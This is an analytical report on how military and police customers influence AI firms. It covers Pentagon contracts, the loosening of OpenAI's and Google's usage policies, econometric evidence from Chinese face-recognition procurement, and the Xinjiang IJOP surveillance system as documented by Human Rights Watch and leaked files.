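The companies also influence the Pentagon. Under the 2025 contracts, they comment on the department's AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, who has studied personal data in military AI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In 2025 the Army also commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab as lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with the private sector, but Toh and Ayoub point out that their advice could still lead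 the Army to use more of their companies' products. When a supplier helps shape the strategy, a later order for its product is weak evidence that the buyer was directing the supplier.

### Security requirements

Armed forces keep secret data on networks cut off from the public internet, and a company that wants to sell AI for use there has to run it on approved equipment. In 2020 the US intelligence agencies awarded contracts for classified cloud computing to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. The contracts are reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars over fifteen years. All of these companies except IBM also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, of which the department had awarded $1 billion by early 2026, according to Toh and Ayoub.

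These conditions favour companies that already meet them. Anthropic first reached military users through Palantir's and Amazon's systems, and Meta also relied on established contractors. Shield AI and Saildrone, start-ups that make drones and unmanned boats, depend on Palantir for key components. A newcomer with a better product may therefore have to pay an established company to deliver it.

A sealed network also limits what the supplier can see. The company may notice when an ordinary customer misuses a chatbot and close the account, but it may never find out about misuse on a classified system. The Intercept notes that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. OpenAI accepts in its principles for such work that its "visibility may appropriately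 be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The military can therefore receive the same model as everyone else with much weaker supervision by the company.

A buyer can set strict conditions and still not know quite what it has bought. In 2025 the Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril, a maker of drones and surveillance towers, was a "black box" because nobody could tell whether unauthorised users were accessing its data. The Army has apparently dealt with the problem since.

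### Changes to company policy

OpenAI's usage policies once banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 10 January 2024 the company removed the second phrase. It kept a rule against using its service to harm people, with developing or using weapons as an example, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI first said it had rewritten the rules to make them clearer. A spokesperson then said, in a statement quoted by Verdict, that the company was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools for open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed this.

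The evidence about timing is unusually good because OpenAI's military work came before the rule change, and the company gave that work as a reason for it. The evidence doesn't show that DARPA asked for the change. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suggested at the time that changing the rule from "military" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined.

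OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October that year, still banned the development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones. Yet in January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms. One successful entry, from Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. Whether that counts as using a weapon depends on how closely one thinks an order is connected to the drone that carries it out.

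OpenAI has not restored its ban on military use. It revised its general *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November, but the principles for national-security work that it published in July set more specific limits. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgement, or attempts to evade the law. It does not rule out intelligence work, offensive operations or every form of help with targeting. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) also applies the principles to the company's existing Pentagon work. Former Pentagon official Caroline Zier now leads the work on these limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

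The ban on mass domestic surveillance might not cover a programme that watched a whole population with legal authority and under some constraints, because OpenAI defines the banned surveillance partly as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring. Such a programme would still be mass surveillance in the sense used here. The ban also protects only people within the jurisdiction of the government doing the watching, so it doesn't cover foreigners abroad.

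Google took longer to change its position and then went further. The principles it adopted after Maven ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. They also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025). Google had never promised to avoid all surveillance, though some headlines implied it had. On 4 February 2025 it removed both pledges. In their place it promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", and cited a need to support the national security of democracies.

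Military demand is a plausible reason for Google's change of policy, but there are others. Its rivals had already relaxed their rules. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. A company may want a new government's goodwill for reasons unrelated to defence contracts.

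Since then Google has moved closer to the military. The Pentagon chose Google's Gemini model for GenAI.mil, the department-wide AI platform that DefenseScoop (2026) dates to December 2025. In 2026 Google and seven other companies, including OpenAI, agreed to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. That wording is important in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

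### How large the military market is

The Brennan Center explainer puts the amount that the Pentagon has allocated to AI-driven programmes since 2016 at "at least some $75 billion". The longer report behind it is more cautious. Toh and Ayoub write that spending forecasts suggest costs "could surpass $75 billion". Five of the programmes they describe would together account for that sum:

| Programme | Amount | What the figure is |
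|---|---|---|
| Golden Dome missile defence | $25 billion | Money that Congress has appropriated |
| Headsets for soldiers | $22 billion | Ceiling of a 2018 contract with Microsoft |
| Palantir software for the Army | $10 billion | Ceiling over ten years |
| Autonomous combat aircraft | $9 billion | Planned spending to 2029 |
| Pentagon cloud computing | $9 billion | Ceiling, with $1 billion awarded |

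Most of the $75 billion has not been spent on AI. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype of its headset, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril. Golden Dome will depend on AI to detect missiles, but much of the money will presumably buy satellites and interceptors. The total also leaves out secret programmes and those where the role of AI is unclear, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It is only a rough sign that the sums are large by most standards but modest beside an annual defence budget of $1 trillion.

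The AI companies' own contracts are much smaller. OpenAI's 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so the contract made up at most 0.5% of revenue. If Google's contract ran for the same two years, it made up about 0.03% of its parent company Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The classified agreements of 2026 may have raised these shares, but growth in ordinary sales has probably lowered them.

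Palantir earned $903 million from defence contracts in fiscal 2025, according to Toh and Ayoub. That is roughly a fifth of its total revenue, which was about $4.5 billion in calendar 2025. Anduril, which sells mainly to governments, earned $912 million from defence. Between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defence revenue typically grew by 54% a year and Anduril's by 143%.

Sceptics can object that a customer who provides half a percent of a company's income can't steer it, and for the main commercial models they are largely right. OpenAI would lose much more than it gained if it made ChatGPT worse for hundreds of millions of users to please the Pentagon. Nothing in the released contracts refutes this objection.

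It is less convincing elsewhere. Companies respond to the revenue they expect as well as the revenue they have, and few customers could grow as much as the Pentagon. A small sum also goes a long way at a young company, as it did at Palantir, or when it pays only for fine-tuning. And the government is not an ordinary customer. After Anthropic refused its terms in 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a step that can cost a supplier more than one lost contract. (Anthropic held out anyway, so this power has limits too.)

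Cheap customisation weakens both the critics' case and the sceptics'. The Pentagon can get what it wants for little money, but the company doesn't have to change what it sells to civilians. Defence money seems to strongly affect specialist firms and special versions of models, but only weakly affect the chatbot that a teacher or nurse uses.

### Two attempts to measure the influence

The conference study by Garcia and Katirai tries to measure how common military and surveillance ties are across computer vision, which individual contracts can't show. For each of the 469 conference sponsors, they first looked for military or surveillance uses on the company's website. If they found none, they searched the web for the company's name with words such as "military" and "surveillance". They also checked the names against six databases of arms makers and surveillance suppliers. They counted sponsors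 with both kinds of ties only in the military group.

By this method, 29% of the sponsors had military ties and 15% had surveillance ties. About a third of the companies in each group did not advertise the connection, which turned up only in outside sources. Garcia and Katirai write that these companies "hide" it, which is possible, but a firm may also leave a small contract off its website because it wouldn't interest other customers. The totals could be too high or too low. A web search would miss secret work, and the 15% understates surveillance ties because it excludes companies with both kinds of ties.

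The sponsors' ties varied by country and field. Among American sponsors, 38% had military ties and 13% had surveillance ties, compared with 9% and 31% among Chinese sponsors. In face recognition, 83% of sponsors were involved in surveillance, though some categories contain very few companies.

In one case study, Garcia and Katirai examine the sponsor of a 2020 competition to make face recognition less biased by gender and skin colour. The competition, run by a workshop at a major European conference, drew 151 participants and more than 1,800 entries. AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company, provided the €2,000 in prize money and helped label the images. Citing the journalist Antony Loewenstein, Garcia and Katirai report that the company's main clients include the Israeli authorities and that its systems operate across the occupied Palestinian territory. They argue that a company that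 monitors Arab communities would naturally want face recognition to become "fairer", since it tends to make more mistakes with people who aren't white.

This possibility is disturbing because researchers who thought they were helping minorities could have helped someone to watch them. The competition tested one-to-one comparisons, but a program that produces better templates of darker faces will usually also be better at picking those faces out of a crowd.

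The case doesn't quite confirm Garcia and Katirai's claim that work on fairness can become a weapon. They don't trace any of the winning methods into an AnyVision product, or show that a security customer asked for the competition. A company might also pay €2,000 to meet promising recruits or improve its reputation. More accurate software also benefits people under surveillance somewhat, because they are less likely to be arrested in place of somebody else.

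A second study, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted papers instead of companies. CSET used language-processing software to find English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and identify the task each one addressed. Papers on tasks that could help with surveillance, such as face recognition, made up 5% to 8% of the total, depending on the region and year. The most common tasks were general ones that could improve many applications.

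The two results measure different things, so they don't contradict each other and neither is the better estimate. Garcia and Katirai count companies with any tie to surveillance, while CSET counts research papers that are mainly about it. Suppose a company publishes a hundred papers, five of them about recognising faces, and sells one product to a police force. Garcia and Katirai would count it as a surveillance company, while CSET would count 5% of its papers as surveillance research. The two sources also cover different years.

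Both methods also misclassify some work. CSET counts research on detecting face "spoofing", which means using a photograph or mask to fool a camera, as surveillance research. Police might want this, but so would any bank that lets customers log in with their faces. Conversely, a general method for finding objects in video doesn't count, though a surveillance company could use it every day. The 5% to 8% therefore reflects what researchers set out to do, not how many of their results were useful for watching people.

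CSET estimates that surveillance's share of research in China was 6% in both 2015 and 2019, although the police there were buying a great deal of surveillance equipment in these years. This is some evidence, though not very strong, that police purchases did not pull research as a whole towards surveillance. The number of surveillance papers may still have risen a lot if total output grew, and companies needn't publish what they develop for the police. Chinese researchers also produced a disproportionate share of the work on a few fast-growing tasks, including crowd counting and person re-identification (recognising the same person on different cameras).

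Neither study shows that security buyers had a causal effect. A company may sponsor a conference and sell to an army simply because it is large. A paper on face recognition may exist because of a police contract, a phone maker or a student's curiosity, and counting papers doesn't show which. Only a comparison of similar companies with and without security contracts could show whether the buyers had an effect, and Chinese procurement records make such a comparison possible.

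## Evidence from China that surveillance contracts change commercial AI

China's finance ministry keeps a database of government purchasing contracts, and Chinese companies have to register new software with the industry ministry. Economists have combined the two sets of records to see what happens to a company's commercial products after it starts working for the police. They can follow the same companies over time and compare those that received different things from the police.

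### Why a police contract could help or hurt commercial products

A face-recognition program needs to learn from an enormous number of faces seen from different angles. China's police have these in video from street cameras, and sometimes also have photographs labelled with names. A firm that processes this video can train its programs on material it couldn't buy anywhere. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI company, who called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

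A firm can use the same data to make products for both police and businesses. For example, once it has trained a program to follow a face from one street camera to the next, it can adapt the program to follow shoppers around a store. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that two products cost less to make together than separately because they share an input. But a police contract also uses inputs that can't be shared, such as engineers' time, so it could either raise or lower a firm's commercial output.

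Beraja and colleagues write this as two production functions:

Commercial software: qc = Fc(dg, dp, s, nc; X, C)

Government software: qg = Fg(dg, dp, s, ng; X, C)

Each pair of letters is a single symbol. The firm makes an amount qc of commercial software and an amount qg of government software, and Fc and Fg are the processes that turn inputs into each. The inputs are:

- dg, the government data that comes with the contract
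- dp, data from private sources
- s, other things that both kinds of software can use, such as tools for managing large datasets
- nc and ng, the staff and equipment working on commercial and government software respectively

X stands for the firm's characteristics, such as its productivity. C stands for the contract's characteristics other than its data, such as political connections. The terms dg, dp and s appear in both lines, while nc and ng each appear in only one.

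Now take two identical firms whose contracts differ only in the amount of government data. For each extra unit of data, the difference in their commercial output is:

Δqc/Δdg = ∂Fc/∂dg + (∂Fc/∂dp)(Δdp/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂s)(Δs/Δdg) + (∂Fc/∂nc)(Δnc/Δdg)

Here Δ means a difference between the two firms. The first term on the right, ∂Fc/∂dg, is the commercial output that an extra unit of government data would add if nothing else changed. This direct effect is positive.

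The other three terms make up the indirect effect. Each is an input's contribution to commercial output multiplied by the change in that input when the firm gets more government data. The firm may gather less private data because it no longer needs as much. Its shared tools will probably improve as it learns to handle more video, and some of its commercial staff may move to the police job. Suppose the government data adds three products and the better tools add one, while the loss of staff and private data removes two. Commercial output then rises by two. If the firm had moved many more of its commercial staff, output would have fallen.

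### Separating the data from the rest of the contract

The records cover 7,837 Chinese companies that make face-recognition AI and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 1,100 of the companies won at least one contract. Under one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with one another because comparing these winners with all other firms would prove little. The winners were older and had more capital to begin with, and a government contract brings money and prestige as well as data. For each prefecture (roughly, a city and the area around it), the researchers counted the high-resolution cameras the government had bought per resident. They called a firm's first police contract "data-rich" if the prefecture was above the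 median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it was below. Both kinds bring money and prestige, but a data-rich contract should bring more footage of faces.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate their method, which is called triple differences. Firm A signs a data-rich contract in 2014 and goes from 10 commercial products to 18 over the next three years, a gain of 8. Firm B signs a data-scarce contract in 2016 and goes from 9 to 16 over its next three years, a gain of 7. Both would have grown somewhat without the contracts because AI was booming, so the method subtracts the gains of firms that had not yet won a contract, which were 3 products during A's three years and 4 during B's. This leaves a gain of 5 for A and 3 for B. The difference of 2 products is the estimated effect of the additional data, whereas comparing only the raw gains would give an estimate of 1.

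This comparison works only if A and B would have made the same gains without the extra data, after subtracting the general boom. The police don't have to choose firms at random.

Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9), a rise of about 20% on their output before the contract. This gain came even though they had also released about 2.9 more government products. The two groups had not clearly differed in output in the two years before the contract.

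Firms also grew after receiving data-scarce contracts, gaining about 5.8 commercial products beyond the general trend, compared with about 7.7 for firms with data-rich contracts. The extra data therefore explains about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract. The rest could come from money, reputation or the smaller amount of data that even data-scarce contracts provide, or the police may have chosen firms that were about to grow.

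### Doubts about the data effect

Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, questioned the use of cameras per resident as a measure of data in an earlier draft. If Harbin, with 10.6 million people, had 100,000 cameras and Daqing, with 2.9 million, had 50,000, the measure would rank Daqing as richer in data, although Harbin would have twice as many cameras and far more faces to film. The measure divides by population because a dense network films the same person many times, which is valuable for training. The published paper also uses the total number of cameras, and the result barely changes.

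Bombardini also asked whether police forces with many cameras might pick firms with better prospects, which is harder to rule out. Beraja and colleagues report that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids. This suggests that companies would accept less money to get the data, but the extra bidders also gave the police more firms to choose from. The firms' similar output before the contract makes it unlikely that the winners' output was already accelerating, and allowing for their age, funding and earlier output makes little difference to the result. Neither check rules out the possibility that police were good at picking companies whose output was about to rise. Political favours are a less likely explanation, because the result holds when the sample is limited to firms whose first contract was outside their home province.

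Misclassified products could also have distorted the result. A program sorted products into commercial and government ones from their descriptions, and it matched human judgement on the customer only 72% of the time. Since government output also rose, government products mislabelled as commercial could create a false commercial gain. But the program was very accurate on government software, and it usually erred by putting commercial products into a residual "general" category. Counting only products that it classified with more confidence did not change the result.

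Beraja and colleagues did not observe what footage each firm received or how the firm used it. Bombardini asked whether the government restricts the use of such data. Even if it does, a firm could keep what its program had learned from the footage. The model treats sharing the data and sharing the trained program as the same thing.

After data-rich contracts, firms also released more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that the data helped indirectly. But the estimated commercial gain hardly changed when Beraja and colleagues controlled for how much of this software a firm had made before its contract, and they conclude that the direct effect is important. This is plausible, though such software is only one of the things a firm might learn to make better by working with the police.

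### Unrest and the purchase of face recognition

Police might buy face recognition to catch thieves or find missing children. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether police also buy it to keep political control, and whether it helps them do so. The study used data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events compiled from news reports worldwide.

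Police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

A third factor could still explain both the unrest and the software orders. A factory closure, for instance, might bring people onto the streets and also change what the local government spends. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather as a source of chance variation. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm may affect whether a crowd gathers in a particular city, but it gives the police no obvious reason to order software three months later. An algorithm selected the weather measures that best predicted unrest from a set of 18 and their combinations. The researchers then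 looked only at the unrest that these predicted.

The effect on purchases was larger by this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather predicted unrest well only when combined with information about whether there was unrest elsewhere on the same day.

The police appear to have used the software. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of those they hired had desk jobs.

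### Whether the purchases reduced later unrest

Beraja and colleagues examined how strongly different places reacted to weather that favours unrest. Simply comparing places by how much face recognition they buy would be misleading, because the biggest buyers are often the places with the most protests. The software might even appear to cause the protests.

Such weather added fewer incidents in places where police had bought more face recognition. An extra standard deviation of past police purchases cut the increase by about a quarter. Where police had bought both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, which suggests that the police needed software to make use of the video. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that places with modern, well-run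 governments simply have calmer residents.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in the basic analysis, but meets it once the analysis accounts for differences in population. Unlike the weather, the purchases are not random, and a police force that invests heavily in face recognition may also arrest more organisers or put more pressure on their families. Beraja and colleagues tested whether past unrest, police hiring or the career ambitions of city leaders could explain the pattern and found that they did not, but other forms of repression are harder to measure.

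China censors its media, so news reports are also an imperfect record of unrest. If the same police forces became better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest would fall even if real unrest did not. Censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors would probably treat differently. Face recognition probably helps Chinese police contain unrest, but how much is uncertain.

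### What the contracts did for the companies

Beraja and colleagues then looked at the firms that supplied the police. They called a police contract "politically motivated" if unrest in the prefecture had been above the median in the previous quarter. They acknowledge that this is a proxy, since the contracts don't state a political motive.

Within two years of winning their first such contract, firms had made about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were commercial, three or four were for government, and the rest were in the general category. The results were similar when the contracts were defined using unrest predicted from the weather.

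Part of the gain might come from winning any government contract in a restless prefecture. In equally restless prefectures, firms that won police contracts for face recognition made almost 10 more products than firms that won such contracts from other public bodies. When the researchers controlled for firm size and contract value, the gap fell to about four products and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, though it remained significant when they used unrest predicted from the weather. They argue that these controls remove too much, because money is one of the ways a contract helps a firm. That is fair if the question is whether police contracts matter, but it also means that a good part of the gain may have come from the size of police budgets rather than from police data.

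Police contracts signed after unrest led to at least as many commercial products as those signed in calmer times, so the political motive did not seem to reduce firms' commercial work.

The contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a firm would start to export, which the researchers take as a sign that its products were internationally competitive. The increase was 3 to 4 percentage points compared with firms that won non-police contracts in similar places. Exporting remained rare, however. Only about 1% of the firms with politically motivated contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. (The estimate gives more weight to firms with many subsidiaries, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

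### Sales of surveillance AI abroad

The same team collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance systems from 2008 to 2021 in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. Among the hundred largest economies, China sold to 83 and the United States to 57.

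About half of China's deals were with established democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies are poorer on average and buy less of other advanced technologies. But after accounting for this, Chinese firms were about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to such countries than their other exports would suggest. American exports showed no such pattern. Neither Chinese foreign aid nor American companies' bans on some sales explained the Chinese pattern. Only three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced a ban, the first in 2018, and the pattern existed before then.

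In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest also increased the chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points. Beraja and colleagues found nothing similar for established democracies, American surveillance AI, or other advanced Chinese technology, though purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

Elections also tended to become less free in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the systems caused this. A government that wants more control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time. Elections declined similarly in autocracies and weak democracies that bought American systems in years of unrest, though that estimate is less certain. One of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became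 a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

The records of deals come largely from company announcements and news reports, which would miss any deals that both sides kept quiet. The researchers know the value of only about 5% of the deals, so they count a small pilot project the same as a national camera network. The study had also not finished peer review by late 2025, when Kao (2025), a co-author, listed it as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had invited the team to resubmit.

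The contract records suggest that Chinese police demand helped companies become exporters. If so, surveillance methods spread in the opposite direction from the boomerang effect. The government first used them on its own population, and companies then sold them abroad. Chinese AI firms also received generous subsidies, so police demand was not the only cause.

### From Chinese police to military AI

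These studies are good evidence that security agencies can change what AI companies make. The companies released more products, including some the police had not ordered, such as software for shops. This differs from procurement pull because the demand for those products didn't have to come from the police. The police supplied facial data, and the firms used what they learned from it in other products.

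However, the buyers were mostly police. Some contracts were with border-control units, national-security units or "smart city" offices, but none were with the armed forces. Military contracts may not have the same effect, because it depends on how useful the data is to other customers. A street camera and a shop camera both record people walking past. Project Maven's labelled drone footage of tanks is much less useful to a shop, so a military contract might occupy a firm's engineers without giving them much to reuse. A military collection of faces or voices would be a closer match to commercial uses.

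Beraja and colleagues suggest that health records and satellite data could stimulate commercial AI in the same way as surveillance data, and mention a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon. On this account, the police stimulated commercial AI because they had a great deal of data that nobody else had, and a health service might do the same.

The evidence covers only face recognition in China, and it ends around 2020. Chatbots learn mainly from text that companies can copy from the web, so exclusive government data probably mattered less for their development than for face recognition. The three studies also share authors and much of their data, so they don't independently confirm one another. The team has published the data behind the first two, so other researchers can check the results.

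By a rough estimate, the extra data from police contracts produced some 700 commercial products, or 1.9 for each of the approximately 390 firms whose first police contract was data-rich. The roughly 6,000 firms that never won a government contract made about 38,000. If police contracts caused all the growth that followed them, they would account for nearer 6,000 products, which is substantial but still a minority of the industry's output. Beraja and colleagues likewise write in *AI-tocracy* that they do not take China's AI innovation to be "primarily rooted in political repression", or its political stability to depend mainly on AI.

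The evidence goes against the idea that security work crowds out civilian uses. Firms that served the police released more commercial products, and the researchers found no sign that other face-recognition firms released fewer. One of their estimates is too large to be believable. Firms that never won a contract released about 24 more products in the two years after unrest in their home area, more than twice the gain from winning a politically motivated contract. It seems more likely that busy, fast-growing cities have both more unrest and more software. The researchers' two other tests, of firms based near a contract winner or owned by the same parent company, found little change in total output.

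"Commercial" describes the customer, not what the product does. One of the researchers' examples of commercial software tracks shoppers through a store and predicts what they will buy, which is surveillance by a company rather than the state. Some of the growth in civilian products may therefore be growth in the monitoring of civilians.

The records also don't cover what happened outside face recognition, as Beraja and colleagues point out. If police money drew an engineer away from a company that makes software for reading X-rays, these figures would not include the loss.

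## Monitoring whole populations in Xinjiang and the Palestinian territories

Chinese contract records show what police forces bought, but not how officers used it on people. The best-documented cases of such use come from Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, and from the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. In both places, a government has cited security to justify watching an entire population, and has stopped people from travelling or locked them up partly based on the output of its computer systems.

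Both governments keep these systems secret, so the kind of evidence behind each claim matters. A government contract is hard to dispute, but it shows only what officials ordered. A leaked police file, if genuine, can show how they used it. Specialists who reverse-engineer software can learn what it was built to do, although some of its functions may never have worked. Witnesses can describe what happened to them but seldom know why. Anonymous insiders may be able to explain the reasons, but outsiders can't check their accounts without supporting documents.

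### How the Xinjiang platform collects and joins data

Most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in Xinjiang. In 2009 Uyghur rioters in its capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. In 2017 the government began interning large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to pick out many of them.

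Much of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The group obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the platform, and the security firm Cure53 reverse engineered it to examine its code and screens. The code and screens are strong evidence of what officers had to record and which alerts they could receive. But Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box".

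According to procurement documents, the platform's sources include street cameras, checkpoints, visitor records from gated housing and schools, and "Wi-Fi sniffers", which pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The app's code shows that the platform also draws on data about parcel deliveries and electricity use. Some checkpoints also have "data doors", which read identifiers from the phones of people who think only their face or identity card is being checked.

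Officials collect the rest of the information in person. Since 2014 the authorities have sent about 200,000 officials on regular home visits, and the app has fields for a resident's height, blood type, bank account and car colour.

The platform links all this data through each person's national identity number. This works unusually well in Xinjiang because residents need the number for many services, including phone accounts. A language model could add little to records that already share the same number.

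A leaked police database from Urumqi, obtained by The Intercept (2021), confirms the scale of the collection. It contained millions of text messages, call records and contact lists, as well as banking records. The files also indicate that the authorities intended the biometric data from "Physicals for All" for policing, although the government described this programme of medical examinations as purely a health measure. If so, this was a police programme that the public believed to be medical, rather than a case of function creep.

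### What the platform flags

Human Rights Watch examined the app's code and found a list of 36 "person types" for officers to look out for. A few are plausibly connected with violence, such as the relatives of suicide bombers and people who know how to make explosives, but many are not, such as people who have too many children, make the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collect money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stop using a smartphone or seldom use their front door. Officers also had to record whether people used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype.

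The app could send an officer to investigate someone because a relative had opened a new phone account or had not come back from a trip abroad.

The platform seems to produce many of these alerts with simple conditional rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, an officer has to find out why. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised. But James Mulvenon, an intelligence specialist at a US government contractor, described the platform to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement.

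Mulvenon examined leaked documents about the platform, while Human Rights Watch had the app's code, which is better evidence of how the alerts work. Neither could see what the central computers did with the data.

The difference may matter less than it appears to, because the authorities needed broad rules and complete records more than sophisticated software to do a great deal of harm. Human Rights Watch puts the number of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang at 13 million. A rule that flagged one in a hundred of them would flag 130,000 people, and ten such rules that flagged different people would flag 1.3 million.

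### From an alert to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it sends an officer a "mission" with the person's details and the reason for the alert. The officer visits, questions the person or their relatives, sometimes searches their phones, and fills in a form stating whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, where there is less time, the code allows for three instructions when the system recognises a wanted person: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or make an immediate arrest.

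People who left Xinjiang have described living under this monitoring. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in police detention. He could move freely for a week after his release, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he had better stay at home.

Nobody can verify such an account on its own, because Human Rights Watch changed the witnesses' names and withheld their home towns. But it collected these interviews for an earlier report, before Cure53 analysed the app, so the match between the interviews and the analysis is fairly convincing.

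The best evidence of what happened on a large scale comes from secret Chinese documents from 2017 that ICIJ published as the China Cables. One bulletin reports that the platform produced the names of 24,412 suspicious people in one week in June 2017. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the breakdown, which covers four areas in southern Xinjiang. After checking the names, officials sent 15,683 people to what they called education and training centres, placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not yet reach another 5,508, some because they could not find them.

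So the authorities locked up about two-thirds of the people whom the platform had named within days, and about 87% of those within reach. Officials did stand between the alert and the camp, but they rarely overruled it. ICIJ reports that the documents called for detention unless officials could rule out the suspicion, which reverses the usual burden of proof. (The figures cover one week near the start of the campaign, so they can't show how often officials followed the platform later.)

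Two other leaked lists help to explain why people were detained. *The Karakax List* analyses records on 311 interned people from one Uyghur county, all of whom had a relative who had gone abroad and not returned. The records show that a person's file could include such a relative, but not how common this was in general, because the list seems to cover only families of this kind. Human Rights Watch studied a list from Aksu prefecture and reported, in a statement republished by IFEX, that the vast majority of people flagged by the platform had been detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

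### The counter-terrorism justification

The China Cables are very probably authentic, though China's embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news". Linguists and specialists consulted by ICIJ judged them genuine, and Mulvenon said they matched the templates of every classified Chinese document he had seen. They also fit other evidence. Satellite images show guarded compounds, and in October 2018 the region's governor acknowledged a system of training institutions, which he said were for people suspected of extremism.

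The embassy also defended the policy, saying that Xinjiang had thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 and none in the three years since the government acted. The violence was real, but the government controls information about it so tightly that outsiders can't confirm those totals.

The platform was an instrument of control over religious and family life, whether or not it also helped counter terrorism. According to The Intercept, the Urumqi database shows that authorities there tracked how much their policies had reduced mosque attendance, and they apparently counted the decline as a success. A sincere fear of terrorism could lead a government to monitor too many people, but it is hard to reconcile with tracking mosque attendance this way, and it doesn't explain why officials should care about family size.

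### Who built the platform

Tenders show that a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. Another company, which CETC fully owned at the time, developed the app. The region's police bought and ran the system. Human Rights Watch also traces part of the design to a Chinese army doctrine of linking sensors, communications and command in one network.

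The role of purely commercial firms is easier to get wrong, because a supplier's name in a program doesn't prove that the supplier's product ever ran. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face-recognition software from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The app did contain the code, but Megvii checked its access records and said that nobody had ever actively used the account. Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the code didn't work and corrected its report.

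CETC also set up a national laboratory in Urumqi in 2017 with the police and the security ministry. It awarded research grants to 16 applicants, and a deputy chief of the Xinjiang police helped chair the panel that chose them. The topics suggest an interest in predicting people's behaviour from their phones and movements. A security customer was clearly directing the research, though it isn't known what became of the projects.

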